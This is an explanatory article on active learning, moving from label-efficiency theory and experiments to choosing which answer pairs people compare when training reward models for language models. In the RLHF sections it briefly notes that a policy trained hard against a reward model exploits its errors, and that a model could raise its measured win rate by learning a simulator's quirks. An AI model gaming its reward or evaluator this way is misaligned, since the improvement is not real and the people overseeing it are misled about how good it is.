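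Dasgupta measured this difference with a number called the splitting index, $\rho$. It concerns pairs of classifiers that both fit the labels so far but differ too much for both to be acceptable. A label removes a pair when it contradicts at least one of the two. The index is the share of these pairs that a good question removes whatever the answer. It is one half for the sleeves and about $\varepsilon$ for the rare shade. Any method needs at least about $1/\rho$ labels, and $d/\rho$ are enough up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures how flexible the class of classifiers is. However, the algorithm that achieves this is far too slow to run.

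Balcan, Hanneke and Wortman argue that such lower bounds should be read with care because each one uses a new, rarer target for every level of precision. A real shade such as sage has a fixed size, so finding it takes about a thousand labels once, and each further decimal place of precision then takes about seven more. They show that for a fixed target, active learning does eventually save labels as the required precision increases, often exponentially, though a shop with money for 2,000 labels may never get near that point.

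Rare categories become harder to learn efficiently as the number of features grows. In *Active Learning of General Halfspaces*, Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma (2025) study linear classifiers on normally distributed data with $d$ features. If the boundary passes through the centre of the data, so that the two classes are equally common, about $d \log(1/\varepsilon)$ chosen labels achieve the same error rate $\varepsilon$ as $d/\varepsilon$ random ones. For 100 features and an error rate of 0.01, that is about 660 chosen labels instead of 10,000 random ones, ignoring constants. If the boundary can lie off-centre, the saving almost disappears unless the pool of unlabelled examples grows exponentially with a power of $d$.

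The bound arises because, with many features, two random examples are almost always nearly at right angles, so finding one member of a rare class barely helps in finding the next. The learner needs roughly $d$ of them before their average points in a useful direction, and finding each one takes about $1/p$ labels if the class makes up a share $p$ of the data. A learner that can ask about examples it makes up is not subject to the bound, but people have to be able to label those examples, and Baum and Lang's labellers often could not.

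### Wrong labels

Binary search never rechecks an answer. Suppose the true cut-off is 0.3 and a member of staff mistakenly labels the first shirt, at 0.5, short-sleeved. The search drops the half that contains the cut-off. Every later answer is "long", so the search settles near 0.5 and the shop misfiles about a fifth of its shirts. If each answer independently has a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in ten answers is 18%. Asking three people about each shirt and taking the majority answer lowers this to 1.2%, but requires 30 labels.

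Accidental mistakes therefore take few extra labels to correct. Disagreement near the boundary takes many more, and binary search requests nearly all its labels there. Suppose a tenth of the shirts have elbow-length sleeves, and the staff call these long 55% of the time. The best rule labels them all "long" and is wrong about 4.5% of all shirts. Labelling them "short" would add one percentage point of error.

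The shop needs about 400 labels from the elbow-length group to see which way the staff lean, since the standard error is then $0.5/\sqrt{400} = 0.025$ and 55% is two standard errors from an even split. Random labelling needs 4,000, because only one shirt in ten is in the group. If the split were 50.5 to 49.5, the wrong rule would lower accuracy by only 0.1 points, and the figures would be 40,000 and 400,000. Choosing which shirts to label cuts the number of labels by a factor of ten in both cases, but the saving is no longer exponential. Ten times the precision now takes a hundred times the labels, where binary search needed only three or four more.

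For two decades, theorists could guarantee a saving with noisy labels only for some kinds of classifier, because their bounds contained a factor such as the disagreement coefficient. This coefficient is based on the classifiers that differ from the best one on at most a share $r$ of the data. The share of the data on which at least one of them disagrees with the best, divided by $r$, gives a ratio, and the coefficient is the largest value of this ratio as $r$ shrinks to the precision wanted. For sleeves, cut-offs within $r$ of the best one disagree with it only on a strip of width $2r$, so the coefficient is 2. For the colour wheel, if the best rule is "nothing is sage", rules that label any small arc sage count as close to it. Together these arcs cover all the data, so at $r = 0.001$ the ratio is 1,000. A learner that requests labels only where plausible classifiers disagree, as Cohn, Atlas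 and Ladner proposed, saves many labels for sleeves and none for the colour wheel.

Hanneke (2025), in *Agnostic Active Learning Is Always Better Than Passive Learning*, removed this factor from the leading term, which dominates at high precision. Up to a constant, that term is now the one for randomly chosen examples multiplied by the error rate of the best classifier available. If that classifier errs on 5% of examples, the optimal learner needs, up to a constant, a twentieth of the labels. The theorem holds for every class of classifiers, which settles a long-standing question. But it applies to a purpose-built algorithm and gives no guarantee for BALD or margin sampling on a neural network.

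### Close to the boundary, but not too close

Bounds of this kind leave out constants and give no rule for choosing which photos to label on a given day. Cui, Mignacco and Mori (2026) worked out the best rule exactly for a simple model in *Towards optimal selection schedules for online active learning*. A linear classifier receives examples one at a time, and the rule must determine immediately whether to request each label. It can use only the margin, here the example's distance from the current boundary. The labels contain no errors.

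When the label budget is fixed and only the final error matters, the best rules found skip both the examples nearest the boundary and those farthest from it. The training rule moves the classifier in proportion to how far an example lies on the wrong side, so an example that is barely wrong changes it little. Examples far from the boundary are rarely wrong, so they rarely change it. The band in between narrows as training goes on. This schedule gave a lower final error than choosing examples at random or always choosing the closest ones, and the improvement was largest with small budgets. A greedy version, which maximised the improvement at each step, used up its labels too early.

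The answer changes if mistakes during training also matter, as they do when a clinic must diagnose every patient. Cui and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to each mistake and $\Delta$ to each label. The greedy rule is then to request a label whenever the chance of a mistake exceeds $\Delta$, which selects the examples closest to the decision boundary. The model still learns little from these, but it would probably have got them wrong. The threshold distance shrinks roughly as $1/t$ with training time $t$. The number of labels grows only as $\ln t$ while the error falls as $1/t$, which recovers the exponential saving. The best schedule requests labels more often than the greedy rule at first, since an early label prevents many later mistakes.

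In a test on chest X-rays for pneumonia, with $\Delta = 0.2$, a simple threshold $K/t$ compared well with four earlier rules. However, the settings of every rule were chosen in hindsight, which a clinic cannot do. The theory's own value for $K$ did worse as labels became more expensive. The theory also covers only linear classifiers. For a small network with one hidden layer, Cui and colleagues give a case where the examples worth labelling barely overlap with those closest to the network's decision boundary.

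### Experiments against random labelling

In theory, the saving in labels can range from exponential to none, and experimental results cover much of that range. A convenient measure is the speed-up factor, the number of labels a strategy needs divided by the number that random choice needs for the same accuracy. A value of 0.5 means the strategy needs half as many labels, and 1.0 means it saves none. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), a review of methods for surveying wildlife, recommends this measure but warns that it assumes both methods reach the same final accuracy. One strategy in the review, which chose examples only for variety, had a factor of exactly 1.0. In an older comparison of seven strategies on long environmental recordings, margin sampling was the only one that never beat random choice.

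The measured saving depends heavily on how sensible the random baseline is. Three-dimensional medical scans are mostly background, so random sampling mostly picks patches with nothing of interest. There was no consensus that active learning reliably beats random choice when *nnActive* (2025) tested eight selection methods on four such data sets with three label budgets. It adds a stricter baseline, random sampling that favours patches containing the organ. A method that beats only the plain version may have learnt no more than where the organ is. *Finally Outshining the Random Baseline* (2026) builds a new method on the same framework and, as its title suggests, earlier methods had struggled to beat random choice.

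The best way to choose examples can also depend on how many are labelled. *Active Learning for Deep Learning-Based Hemodynamic Parameter Estimation* (2025) trained networks to estimate properties of blood flow. Random choice improved the model most with 4, 8, 16 and 32 training examples. With 64 and 128 the order reversed, and one strategy did as well with 64 examples as the others did with 128. Stopping at 32 examples would have led to a different conclusion, but researchers rarely vary the stopping point, according to *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters* (2025).

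*No Free Lunch in Active Learning* (2025) tested seven strategies on ten text tasks, using numerical representations from seven language models. No strategy was best in every case, and the ranking depended on both the task and the representation. Margin sampling did well on some data sets, while BADGE and entropy were more consistent. Choosing a varied first batch instead of a random one gave a notable early lead, provided the representations were good.

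*BoSS* (2026) estimates how much selection strategies could still improve. It builds an oracle that picks the best of several strategies' proposals using information no real learner has. On ImageNet, a large photo collection, with a strong pretrained network called DINOv2, the oracle's accuracy gain over random choice was about twice that of the best practical strategy. The pool therefore contains better choices than current strategies find, but nobody knows how to recognise them without the labels.

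Selection has less to add when other methods have already reduced the need for labels. A network pretrained on unlabelled data, for example, starts with most of the features it needs. *ActiveLLM* (Bayer, Lutz and Reuter, 2026) tabulates earlier studies of active learning with pretrained language models. In seven of them, the same model chose the texts and was trained on them. Of these seven, three reported mixed results against random choice, one found small gains only in later rounds, one found gains mainly when one class was rare, and two reported clearer improvements.

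Semi-supervised learning also trains the model on its own confident guesses, so it can learn from the 98,000 photos that the shop never labels, whereas active learning only ranks them. The shop should therefore try such methods first, then measure how many more labels selection saves. In Bayer and colleagues' experiments on a news-sorting task with 32 labels, SetFit, a training method designed for very few examples, did better with random examples than ordinary training did with chosen ones. SetFit with chosen examples did best.

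### Letting a language model choose

A language model can choose which texts people should label before any labels exist, which avoids the cold start. ActiveLLM gives a model such as GPT-4 a description of the task and up to 200 unlabelled texts, and prompts it to reason step by step and choose 32. People label those, and BERT, a much smaller language model, trains on them.

Bayer and colleagues used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to choose which examples to label for eight standard language tasks known as GLUE. Accuracy was higher than with random choice on every task. The largest gain with GPT-4 was 17 percentage points, on judging the sentiment of film reviews. Least confidence, entropy, BALD and a clustering method often did no better than random choice with the few labels available.

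These gains deserve some caution. For the GLUE tasks, Bayer and colleagues shuffled each data set once and trained five models, so the random baseline rests on a single draw of 32 examples per task, which can be much better or worse than average. They repeated the draw five times on the task they used to design the prompt, sorting posts about computer security. There, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.68 with random choice to 0.72 with the prompt they went on to use. Other wordings of the prompt scored between 0.63 and 0.73. This gain of about four points is more believable than one of 17, though the prompt was tuned on the same task.

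The advantage was also short-lived on the film reviews, where GPT-4's choices did no better than random ones after about 100 labels. They were more useful as a starting set for other methods. Fifty texts chosen by GPT-4 helped least confidence and entropy get past their cold start, but did not do the same for BALD or the clustering method.

A language model that can judge which reviews would be instructive can usually also classify them as positive or negative. Bayer and colleagues want to end up with a small classifier because it costs little to run and keeps later data private. The privacy benefit is only partial, since the large model still receives the unlabelled texts during selection. Using a language model for selection makes most sense when its own labels are not good enough, as with specialist categories that only the shop's staff understand.

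Language models can also reduce the computation needed to score examples. *Language Model-Driven Data Pruning Enables Efficient Active Learning* (Azeemi, Qazi and Raza, 2026) presents ActivePrune, which cuts the pool by 75% before the usual strategy ranks the rest. A very fast model that uses counts of five-word sequences first keeps texts that look like ordinary language. A language model with two billion parameters then classifies some of the others as suitable or unsuitable for training. After every round, ActivePrune adjusts the scores to favour texts unlike those just labelled.

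One study timed five rounds of active learning on 223,000 sentence pairs for translating computing texts from English to German. It measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation's overlap with a reference translation out of 100.

| How the pool shrinks | Total time | BLEU after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 46.2 hours | 30.57 |
| At random | 11.5 hours | 30.09 |
| Language model judges every sentence | 21.5 hours | 30.46 |
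| ActivePrune | 11.7 hours | 30.97 |

ActivePrune is about four times as fast as no pruning, but so is discarding three quarters of the pool at random. ActivePrune's language model adds 0.9 points of BLEU over random pruning and takes about 14 minutes of extra computation. In classifying news and film reviews, ActivePrune ended within about a quarter of a point of the unpruned pool, and random pruning was less than a point behind. With a large pool, scoring a random quarter of it is a quick first thing to try.

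Instead of training a language model on examples, a user can put them in the prompt to show it what to do. Choosing examples for this purpose has proved harder. Osman, Merrett and Middleton (2026), in *Activation-Based Active Learning for In-Context Learning*, tested whether a model's activations, the numbers its layers compute while reading, indicate which examples will help. They paired each of about 1,000 candidate examples with every test question, scored the activations by their average, spread, shape and largest value, and measured accuracy on the same prompts.

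The scores hardly tracked accuracy. Their rank correlation with it, which is 1 or −1 when the scores perfectly predict how the candidates rank and 0 when they are useless, never exceeded 0.33 in magnitude. In a closer look at one set of science questions, no score picked the best example, and some examples made the model less accurate than it was with no example. The scores did this poorly even though they were calculated using the test questions, which a user choosing examples in advance would not have. Osman and colleagues tested only prompts with a single example. They still recommend other signals, such as the model's uncertainty, so the result is evidence against this family of scores, not against choosing prompts in general.

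### What a label costs

Nearly all these experiments simulate the labeller. A program hides the labels of a fully labelled data set and reveals them instantly on request, with every label costing the same. Real labellers make mistakes, take longer over some examples than others, and may decline to answer. Proactive learning, a variant from 2008, therefore chooses the labeller as well as the example and takes the cost of each into account.

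Labelling effort matters most because selection picks examples that are hard to label. Suppose a random photo takes five seconds to label and one that confuses the model takes twelve. Then 2,000 random photos take 2.8 hours and 1,000 chosen ones take 3.3, so the work takes longer even with half the labels. Selection can also favour examples that are easy to label. In medical scans, background regions take almost no effort to mark, and *nnActive* introduces a measure that allows for this. Studies that record time are more informative than those that count labels. Azeemi and colleagues cite a study in which active learning saved up to 30% of annotation time when marking terms in clinical texts.

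Language models can label examples cheaply, and random errors in their labels are tolerable. Suppose a labeller gives the wrong answer on a random share $\eta$ of the elbow-length shirts. A 55 to 45 split then appears in the labels as a majority share of $0.5 + 0.05(1 - 2\eta)$, and the number of labels needed to detect it grows by a factor of $1/(1-2\eta)^2$. For an error rate of 10% the factor is 1.6, so if each label costs a fiftieth as much as an error-free one, the total cost falls to about 3% of what it would have been.

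More labels do not correct consistent errors. If a language model always labels ponchos as coats, the shop's classifier will learn to do the same. Xia and colleagues report that language models' answers on psychological tests resemble those of people from Western, educated, industrialised societies, so some of their errors will be consistent. Active learning may make this problem worse, because it selects examples that confused one model, and the language model labelling them could well get the same ones wrong. Sending easy examples to the language model and hard ones to people addresses this directly. But Xia and colleagues also describe FreeAL, in which a large and a small language model improve results together without human labels.

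Retraining between rounds takes time too. Bayer and colleagues measured how long the older strategies took to choose 32 texts, about five at a time. On the largest GLUE task, least confidence took about five hours and BALD about 27. On another task, BALD had not finished after 48 hours. At 20 seconds a text, one person could label nearly 900 randomly chosen texts in those five hours. Larger batches reduce the waiting but make the texts within each batch more redundant.

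*Can AI be Easy?* (Menzies, Srinivasan and Ganguly, 2026) tests an active learner of about 80 lines of code on 124 optimisation problems, which range from tuning a program's settings to managing software projects and setting prices. Each problem is a table, and labelling a row means measuring how well it performs. With fewer than 100 labels, the learner found rows 85–95% as good as the reference optimum, even though some tables have over 100,000 rows. Active learning suits these problems because the learner only has to find one good row. Menzies and colleagues also filtered papers for literature reviews. On three of four collections of papers, their program matched an earlier active learner with about a third of the labels. On the fourth, it learnt faster but found fewer of the relevant papers in the end.

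Labels usually remain in use after the model they were chosen for has been replaced. If the shop replaces its network next year, it will still have 2,000 photos chosen to reduce the old network's uncertainty. Bayer and colleagues report that several studies found unsatisfactory results when examples chosen using one model were used to train another. A random sample doesn't depend on a particular model in this way.

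## Choosing which answers people compare

A photo of a coat has a correct category, but many of the things people want from a model have no single correct label. Suppose the shop trains a language model to answer customers' questions, and a customer asks whether a coat will cope with heavy rain. Thousands of answers would be acceptable, some better than others. Staff take a long time to write an ideal answer, and one person might score an answer 7 out of 10 and another 5. But most people can quickly tell which of two answers they prefer. The shop can use that preference as the label, but it has to decide which two answers to show.

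### From one choice to a trained model

Researchers call this kind of training reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard version:

1. The language model trains on answers that people wrote, until it produces reasonable answers of its own.
2. People compare pairs of its answers.
3. A reward model learns to predict those choices. It is usually a copy of the language model that outputs one number, the reward, instead of text.
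4. Further training adjusts the language model so that its answers earn higher rewards, with a penalty for moving far from the starting version.

The penalty is there because the reward model makes mistakes, and a language model trained heavily to maximise the reward model's scores exploits those mistakes. Researchers call the language model in the last step the policy.

A formula published by Bradley and Terry in 1952 links rewards to choices. If answers $A$ and $B$ have rewards $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a person prefers $A$ is

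$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to "It copes with showers, but the seams leak in heavy rain" and 0.7 to "Yes, it's a lovely coat". The difference is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a staff member prefers the honest answer is $1/(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.69$. Adding 10 to both rewards would not change this probability, so comparisons give information only about differences between rewards.

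Fitting works as it did for the photos. The loss is $-\ln 0.69 = 0.37$ if the staff prefer the honest answer and $-\ln 0.31 = 1.17$ otherwise. The slope of the loss is the prediction minus the label, so a gradient step raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's, each in proportion to 0.31 after the expected choice or 0.69 after the surprising one.

### Asking where the predictors disagree

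In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used human comparisons to train simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. Contractors watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. Each choice took three to five seconds, so a task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

The program fitted several reward predictors, each to a different random sample of people's choices so far. It then drew a large number of clip pairs and sent people the ones on which the predictors' choices varied most. This is query by committee, applied to comparisons instead of categories. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) gives the disagreement score as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of predictors that favour the first clip, which is the same form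 as success variance.

Choosing pairs this way did not reliably help. Christiano and colleagues called their score a crude approximation and reported that it made the results worse in some tasks. VITALab's summary, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2024), lists the versions they compared: one chose pairs at random, one had a single predictor, and one collected all its comparisons at the start of training. The version with only early comparisons did poorly. As an agent improves, it soon behaves in ways that no early clip showed, and Christiano and colleagues found that fresh comparisons kept it from exploiting weaknesses in the reward predictor. The timing of the comparisons therefore mattered more reliably than the choice of pairs.

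Later work on agents also had mixed results. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), choosing pairs by disagreement helped a simulated robot arm on some tasks, particularly opening a drawer, and made no difference on others. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation written to explain the mixed 2017 results, concludes that the benefit over random pairs depends strongly on the environment and the task.

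### Many small heads on one network

Training ten separate copies of a large language model to form a committee would take far too much computation. Most of a reward model's parameters are in its backbone, the layers that turn a question and an answer into a list of features. A small network on top, the head, turns those features into a reward. Many heads can share one backbone, so a committee of heads adds little computation.

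Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, did this at Google DeepMind with ten heads on a frozen backbone. Their reward model is an epistemic neural network, a network with an extra input $z$ that selects one of several plausible versions of its output. Here $z$ is the number of the head. Each head starts with different random parameters, and a penalty keeps it near its starting point, so the heads continue to differ where the data don't force them to agree.

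They also tested whether the heads' disagreement was informative, by predicting several choices together. Predictions of single choices can't test this, because the heads' average can be 50% whether or not they agree, as with the shirt-dress and the kimono. If every head gives 50%, two members of staff will make the same choice half the time. If half the heads give 95% and the others 5%, the two will agree about 90% of the time, because one of the two groups of heads is right. After 40,000 comparisons, a reward model with one head predicted single choices about as well as the ten heads did, but the ten heads were much better at predicting several choices together.

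### Picking the pair

Suppose the language model has written four answers to the question about the coat, and a reward model with two heads scores them:

| Answer | Head 1 | Head 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | −1 | −4 |
| D | −4 | −1 |

Both heads score A and B well above C and D. They disagree about which of A and B is better, and disagree more about C and D.

The infomax rule computes each head's probability that one answer in a pair beats the other, and picks the pair for which these probabilities vary most. One head gives A a 73% chance of beating B, and the other gives it 27%. Their estimates for C beating D are 95% and 5%. For A beating C they are 95% and 99%, so that comparison would reveal almost nothing. Infomax therefore picks C and D for the staff to compare. The shop will learn a lot about the reward model from their choice, but neither answer should ever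 be shown to a customer.

Double Thompson sampling avoids this. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, is a rule for choosing among options of uncertain value. It draws one plausible model at random and takes the best option according to that model, so it picks each option about as often as that option is likely to be the best. The double version draws two heads and shows people the answer that each scores highest. In the example, head 1 scores A highest and head 2 scores B highest, so the staff compare the two good answers. If both draws produce the same answer, the program redraws the second head up to 30 times, then uses a random answer as the second if they still match.

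Dwaracherla and colleagues compared both rules with random pairs and with Boltzmann exploration, which favours answers with high rewards but uses only one head. For each question, the small model Gemini Nano wrote 100 answers, and each method chose two to compare. To test the reward model, they had it pick the best of 100 new answers and measured how often that answer beat an ordinary one from Gemini Nano. Infomax did very well early on but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling, probably because it kept asking about poor answers. Double Thompson sampling needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the performance that random pairs reached with 30,000. Boltzmann exploration did worse than double Thompson sampling, which is evidence that the estimate of uncertainty contributed to the saving.

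All these rules choose one pair per question, so a batch can still contain redundant comparisons, as with BALD. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) combines random draws of the reward with optimal experimental design to choose a set of comparisons at once, which people can answer in parallel.

### Efficient Exploration at Scale

In the 2024 experiments the language model itself never changed. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind study from March 2026, Asghari, Chute and colleagues trained the language model as the choices came in. They used a Gemma model with nine billion parameters and about 200,000 training questions on subjects from writing to mathematics. They grouped the questions into batches of 64, and each question produced one choice between two answers. They measured the win rate, which is the average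 probability, over 1,000 unseen questions, that the trained model's answer beats the starting model's.

They compared four algorithms:

- Offline RLHF collects all the choices on answers from the starting model, then fits the reward model, then trains the language model.
- Periodic RLHF stops after every 400 batches, or 25,600 choices, trains both models again from their starting points on all the choices so far, and collects the next choices on the new model's answers.
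- Online RLHF makes a small update to both models after every batch. For each question the current language model writes sixteen answers, and people compare two of them picked at random.
- Information-directed exploration is online RLHF with chosen pairs. It shows people the two answers, out of the sixteen, for which the probability of winning varies most across 100 heads.

Each head adds the output of a small trainable network to that of a small network with fixed random parameters. Where there are plenty of choices to train on, the trainable network learns to compensate for the random one, but where there are none, the random outputs remain and the heads disagree. Together, the heads increase the number of parameters by well under 5%.

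The rule for choosing pairs is the infomax rule, which lost in 2024. The term "information-directed sampling" comes from bandit research, where the method weighs what a choice would reveal against how far it falls short of the best option. This version considers only what a choice would reveal. It may do better than in 2024 because the sixteen answers come from a model that keeps improving, so fewer of them are poor, but Asghari and colleagues did not test that explanation.

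In one of their examples, the task was to say whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. The pair with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing, so a person's choice between them would mean nothing. The pair with the highest variance was "positive" and "Neutral".

Earlier versions of online training improved the language model for a while, but then its performance collapsed. The update for an answer $Y$ compared with $Y'$ is proportional to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$, where $p$ is the reward model's probability that $Y$ wins. Asghari and colleagues add a small positive constant, called an affirmative nudge, to $p - \tfrac{1}{2}$. The language model then gets slightly more encouragement than discouragement for its own answers, and the collapse does not happen.

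Information-directed exploration needed fewer than 20,000 choices to reach the win rate that offline RLHF reached with 200,000. That tenfold reduction combines the effects of updating online and choosing pairs. The fair test of choosing pairs is a comparison with online RLHF, which samples the same number of answers and differs mainly in taking two at random. Asghari and colleagues plot the win rates of all four algorithms but state a multiple only for the whole method. Periodic and online RLHF both did much better than offline RLHF, and choosing pairs improved further on online RLHF. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, the simpler methods "help but do not close the gap". If updating online alone cut the choices needed by a factor of three, for example, choosing pairs would account for a further factor of about 3.3. The tenfold figure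 therefore overestimates what a shop would gain by choosing pairs if it already updated its model every week.

#### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also project that a million choices with their method would match a billion with offline RLHF, a gain of 1,000. Nobody has run either experiment. They fitted a curve of the form

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5\,(n/a)^{-b}$$

to the win rate $w$ after $n$ choices, with separate values of $a$ and $b$ for each method, and extended the curves. Setting the two win rates equal shows that the number of offline choices needed to match $n$ chosen ones grows as $n^{k}$, where $k$ is the ratio of the two values of $b$. Going from 200,000 matched by 20,000 to a billion matched by a million requires $k$ to be about 2.2. If the true value were 1.8, a million chosen comparisons would match about 230 million, for a gain of 230. The experiments had 200,000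 training questions, so the projection extends the offline curve about 5,000-fold.

The curve also relies on the assumption that the win rate keeps rising towards 1, but in the 2024 experiments every method's win rate appeared to level off. Dwaracherla and colleagues attributed this to the reward model's limited capacity.

A simulator, not people, made all of these choices. A reward model built on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human choices scored the two answers, and the program drew a winner using the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulated people therefore all share the same tastes and follow exactly the formula that the reward model in training assumes. The same simulator also computed the win rates, so the language model could raise its win rate by learning the simulator's quirks. The tenfold saving is solid evidence about learning from this simulator, but it could be smaller with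 real staff. Using real staff would weaken the projection much more, because the projection depends on the shape of the curves far outside the measured range.

### Picking answers that differ in quality

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) compared nine ways of picking pairs of answers. For each question, 30 openly available language models each wrote an answer. The program predicted a reward and an uncertainty for every answer, again with a committee of small heads, and picked two. A language model then rated each of the two from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the answer with the higher average was taken as the preferred one.

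Four of the methods don't use predicted rewards:

- Random picks any two answers.
- MaxMin has the judge rate all 30 and takes the best and the worst.
- UltraFeedback has the judge rate four random answers, and pairs the best with one of the others.
- DeltaQwen always pairs the answers of a very small and a much larger Qwen model, and counts the larger model's answer as the winner without asking the judge.

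Three of the methods, infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB, come from research on duelling bandits, the mathematical problem of finding the best option through comparisons. MaxMinLCB looks for a strong answer and its most dangerous rival. The two new methods look for large differences in quality. Double reversed Thompson sampling pairs the best answer under one random draw of the rewards with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, measured from the top of one answer's plausible range to the bottom of the other's. In the example with four answers, both new methods would pair A or B with C or D.

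Melikidze and colleagues used the resulting comparisons to train an eight-billion-parameter language model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model directly on the choices, without a reward model. They also used the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which they tested on a benchmark. The table gives the gain over the starting model, which scored 0.506 on average in four tests of the language model and 0.290 in the test of the reward model.

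| Method | Answers judged per question | Gain, language model | Gain, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| UltraFeedback | 4 | 0.036 | 0.287 |
| MaxMin | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
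| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |

The paper estimates that differences below 0.008 for the language model and 0.02 for the reward model could be due to chance. All three bandit methods trained a worse language model than random pairs did. The two new methods achieved nearly three times the gain of random pairs, and language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by these methods beat those trained on 60,000 random ones. The paper reports this as a saving of five sixths. The saving was much smaller for the reward model, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match training on the full set without active selection.

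The advantage depended partly on the training algorithm. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, the new methods stayed among the best, but random pairs also did very well once there were enough of them. DeltaQwen, which had been the best method with DPO, dropped sharply.

The method needs fewer comparisons but can require more computation. Generating 30 answers to each of 10,000 questions produces 300,000 answers, whereas 60,000 random pairs require 120,000. Comparisons are also cheap when a language model is the judge, so the method is worthwhile mainly when people do the judging. Melikidze and colleagues used an automatic judge to make a large controlled comparison of methods affordable, and they did not test whether the methods would rank the same with human judges.

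### Near-ties or large gaps

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, recommend nearly the opposite. In their setting, each question already comes with two answers, and the program chooses which pairs people should compare. The aim is a reward model that correctly predicts which answer people prefer in every pair.

Zhao and Jun compute a range of plausible values for the difference in reward between two answers. Suppose the estimated difference is 2.0, give or take 1.5, for one pair and 0.3, give or take 0.8, for another. The first estimate is more uncertain, but its whole range, from 0.5 to 3.5, is above zero, so the winner is already clear. The second range runs from −0.5 to 1.1, so either answer could be better. Zhao and Jun rank pairs by the uncertainty minus the size of the estimated difference, which is −0.5 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second,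 so people compare the second pair.

Zhao and Jun's rule can need far fewer comparisons than a method that reduces uncertainty evenly. Suppose $d$ pairs have nothing in common, and the reward difference is 1 for every pair except one, where it is a small $\varepsilon$. The even method needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, because it keeps sampling all the pairs until the hardest is settled. Zhao and Jun's rule needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. For 100 pairs and a difference of 0.1, that is about 200 comparisons instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

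They tested the rule on human choices that Anthropic had collected about helpful and harmless answers. They froze a small Gemma model, trained only a linear head on top of it, and added 50 comparisons at a time. Over 50 runs, reward models trained on the rule's selections predicted held-out choices better than those trained on random selections or on the selections of four other methods. One of those four, which picked the closest predicted ties, did worse early on but nearly caught up later. The rule also did better on average when the reward models picked the best of eight new answers, though some of the differences could be due to chance. Real people made these choices, so the test is more convincing in that respect than the simulations, although the choices were made before the experiment.

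Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, also found that near-ties are informative. In a simulation with 100 items of unknown quality, they paired items to maximise $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is now the predicted probability that one item beats the other, so they favoured pairs expected to tie. Their method used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and a Bradley-Terry model with random pairs needed more than 17,500 to estimate the items' quality better. But each item had its own score, whereas a reward model has to generalise to answers that nobody has compared.

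#### Do the two approaches have different aims?

Part of the conflict comes from how each method uses the comparisons. DPO trains the language model directly on every choice, raising the probability of the winning answer and lowering that of the loser. At the start of training, all comparisons push equally hard. If people prefer A with probability $p$, the average push towards A is proportional to $p - (1-p) = 2p - 1$. This is 0.1 for a pair that splits people 55 to 45 and 0.9 for one that splits them 95 to 5, so the near-tie gives a ninth of the training signal. In addition, 45% of its labels favour the less popular answer, and training on it may teach the language model to avoid a good answer. Melikidze and colleagues found that double Thompson sampling often compared two strong answers.

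With a reward model, the pairs that people compare can differ from the pairs that train the language model. Asghari and colleagues ask people about the most uncertain pair, update the reward model, and then train the language model partly on the answers with the highest and lowest predicted rewards. These extra pairs give a strong training signal, and people don't have to compare answers when the winner is obvious.

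The reward model's intended use also helps explain why double Thompson sampling won in 2024 and lost to random pairs in 2026. Dwaracherla and colleagues used the reward model to find the best of 100 answers from a single language model, so it had to distinguish between good answers. Melikidze and colleagues tested theirs on a general benchmark and drew their candidates from 30 models of very different quality.

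Different aims are only part of the explanation, because DeltaUCB also produced the best reward model. Liu and colleagues' formula for the information in one comparison suggests a reason. It multiplies $p(1-p)$ by the square of the difference between the two answers' features. The $p(1-p)$ factor is largest for ties, but two answers that tie are often nearly the same, which makes the difference in features small.

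Suppose that answers differ in only one feature, such as how much useful detail they contain, and that the reward rises in proportion to it. If the reward difference between two answers is $s$ and people prefer the better one with probability $p$, the information their choice gives about how much the feature matters is proportional to $s^2 p(1-p)$. This is 0.01 for a near-tie with $s = 0.2$, 0.44 for $s = 2.4$, and 0.09 for $s = 6$. The peak is at about $s = 2.4$, so the most informative pair in this simple case is one where people prefer the better answer 92% of the time.

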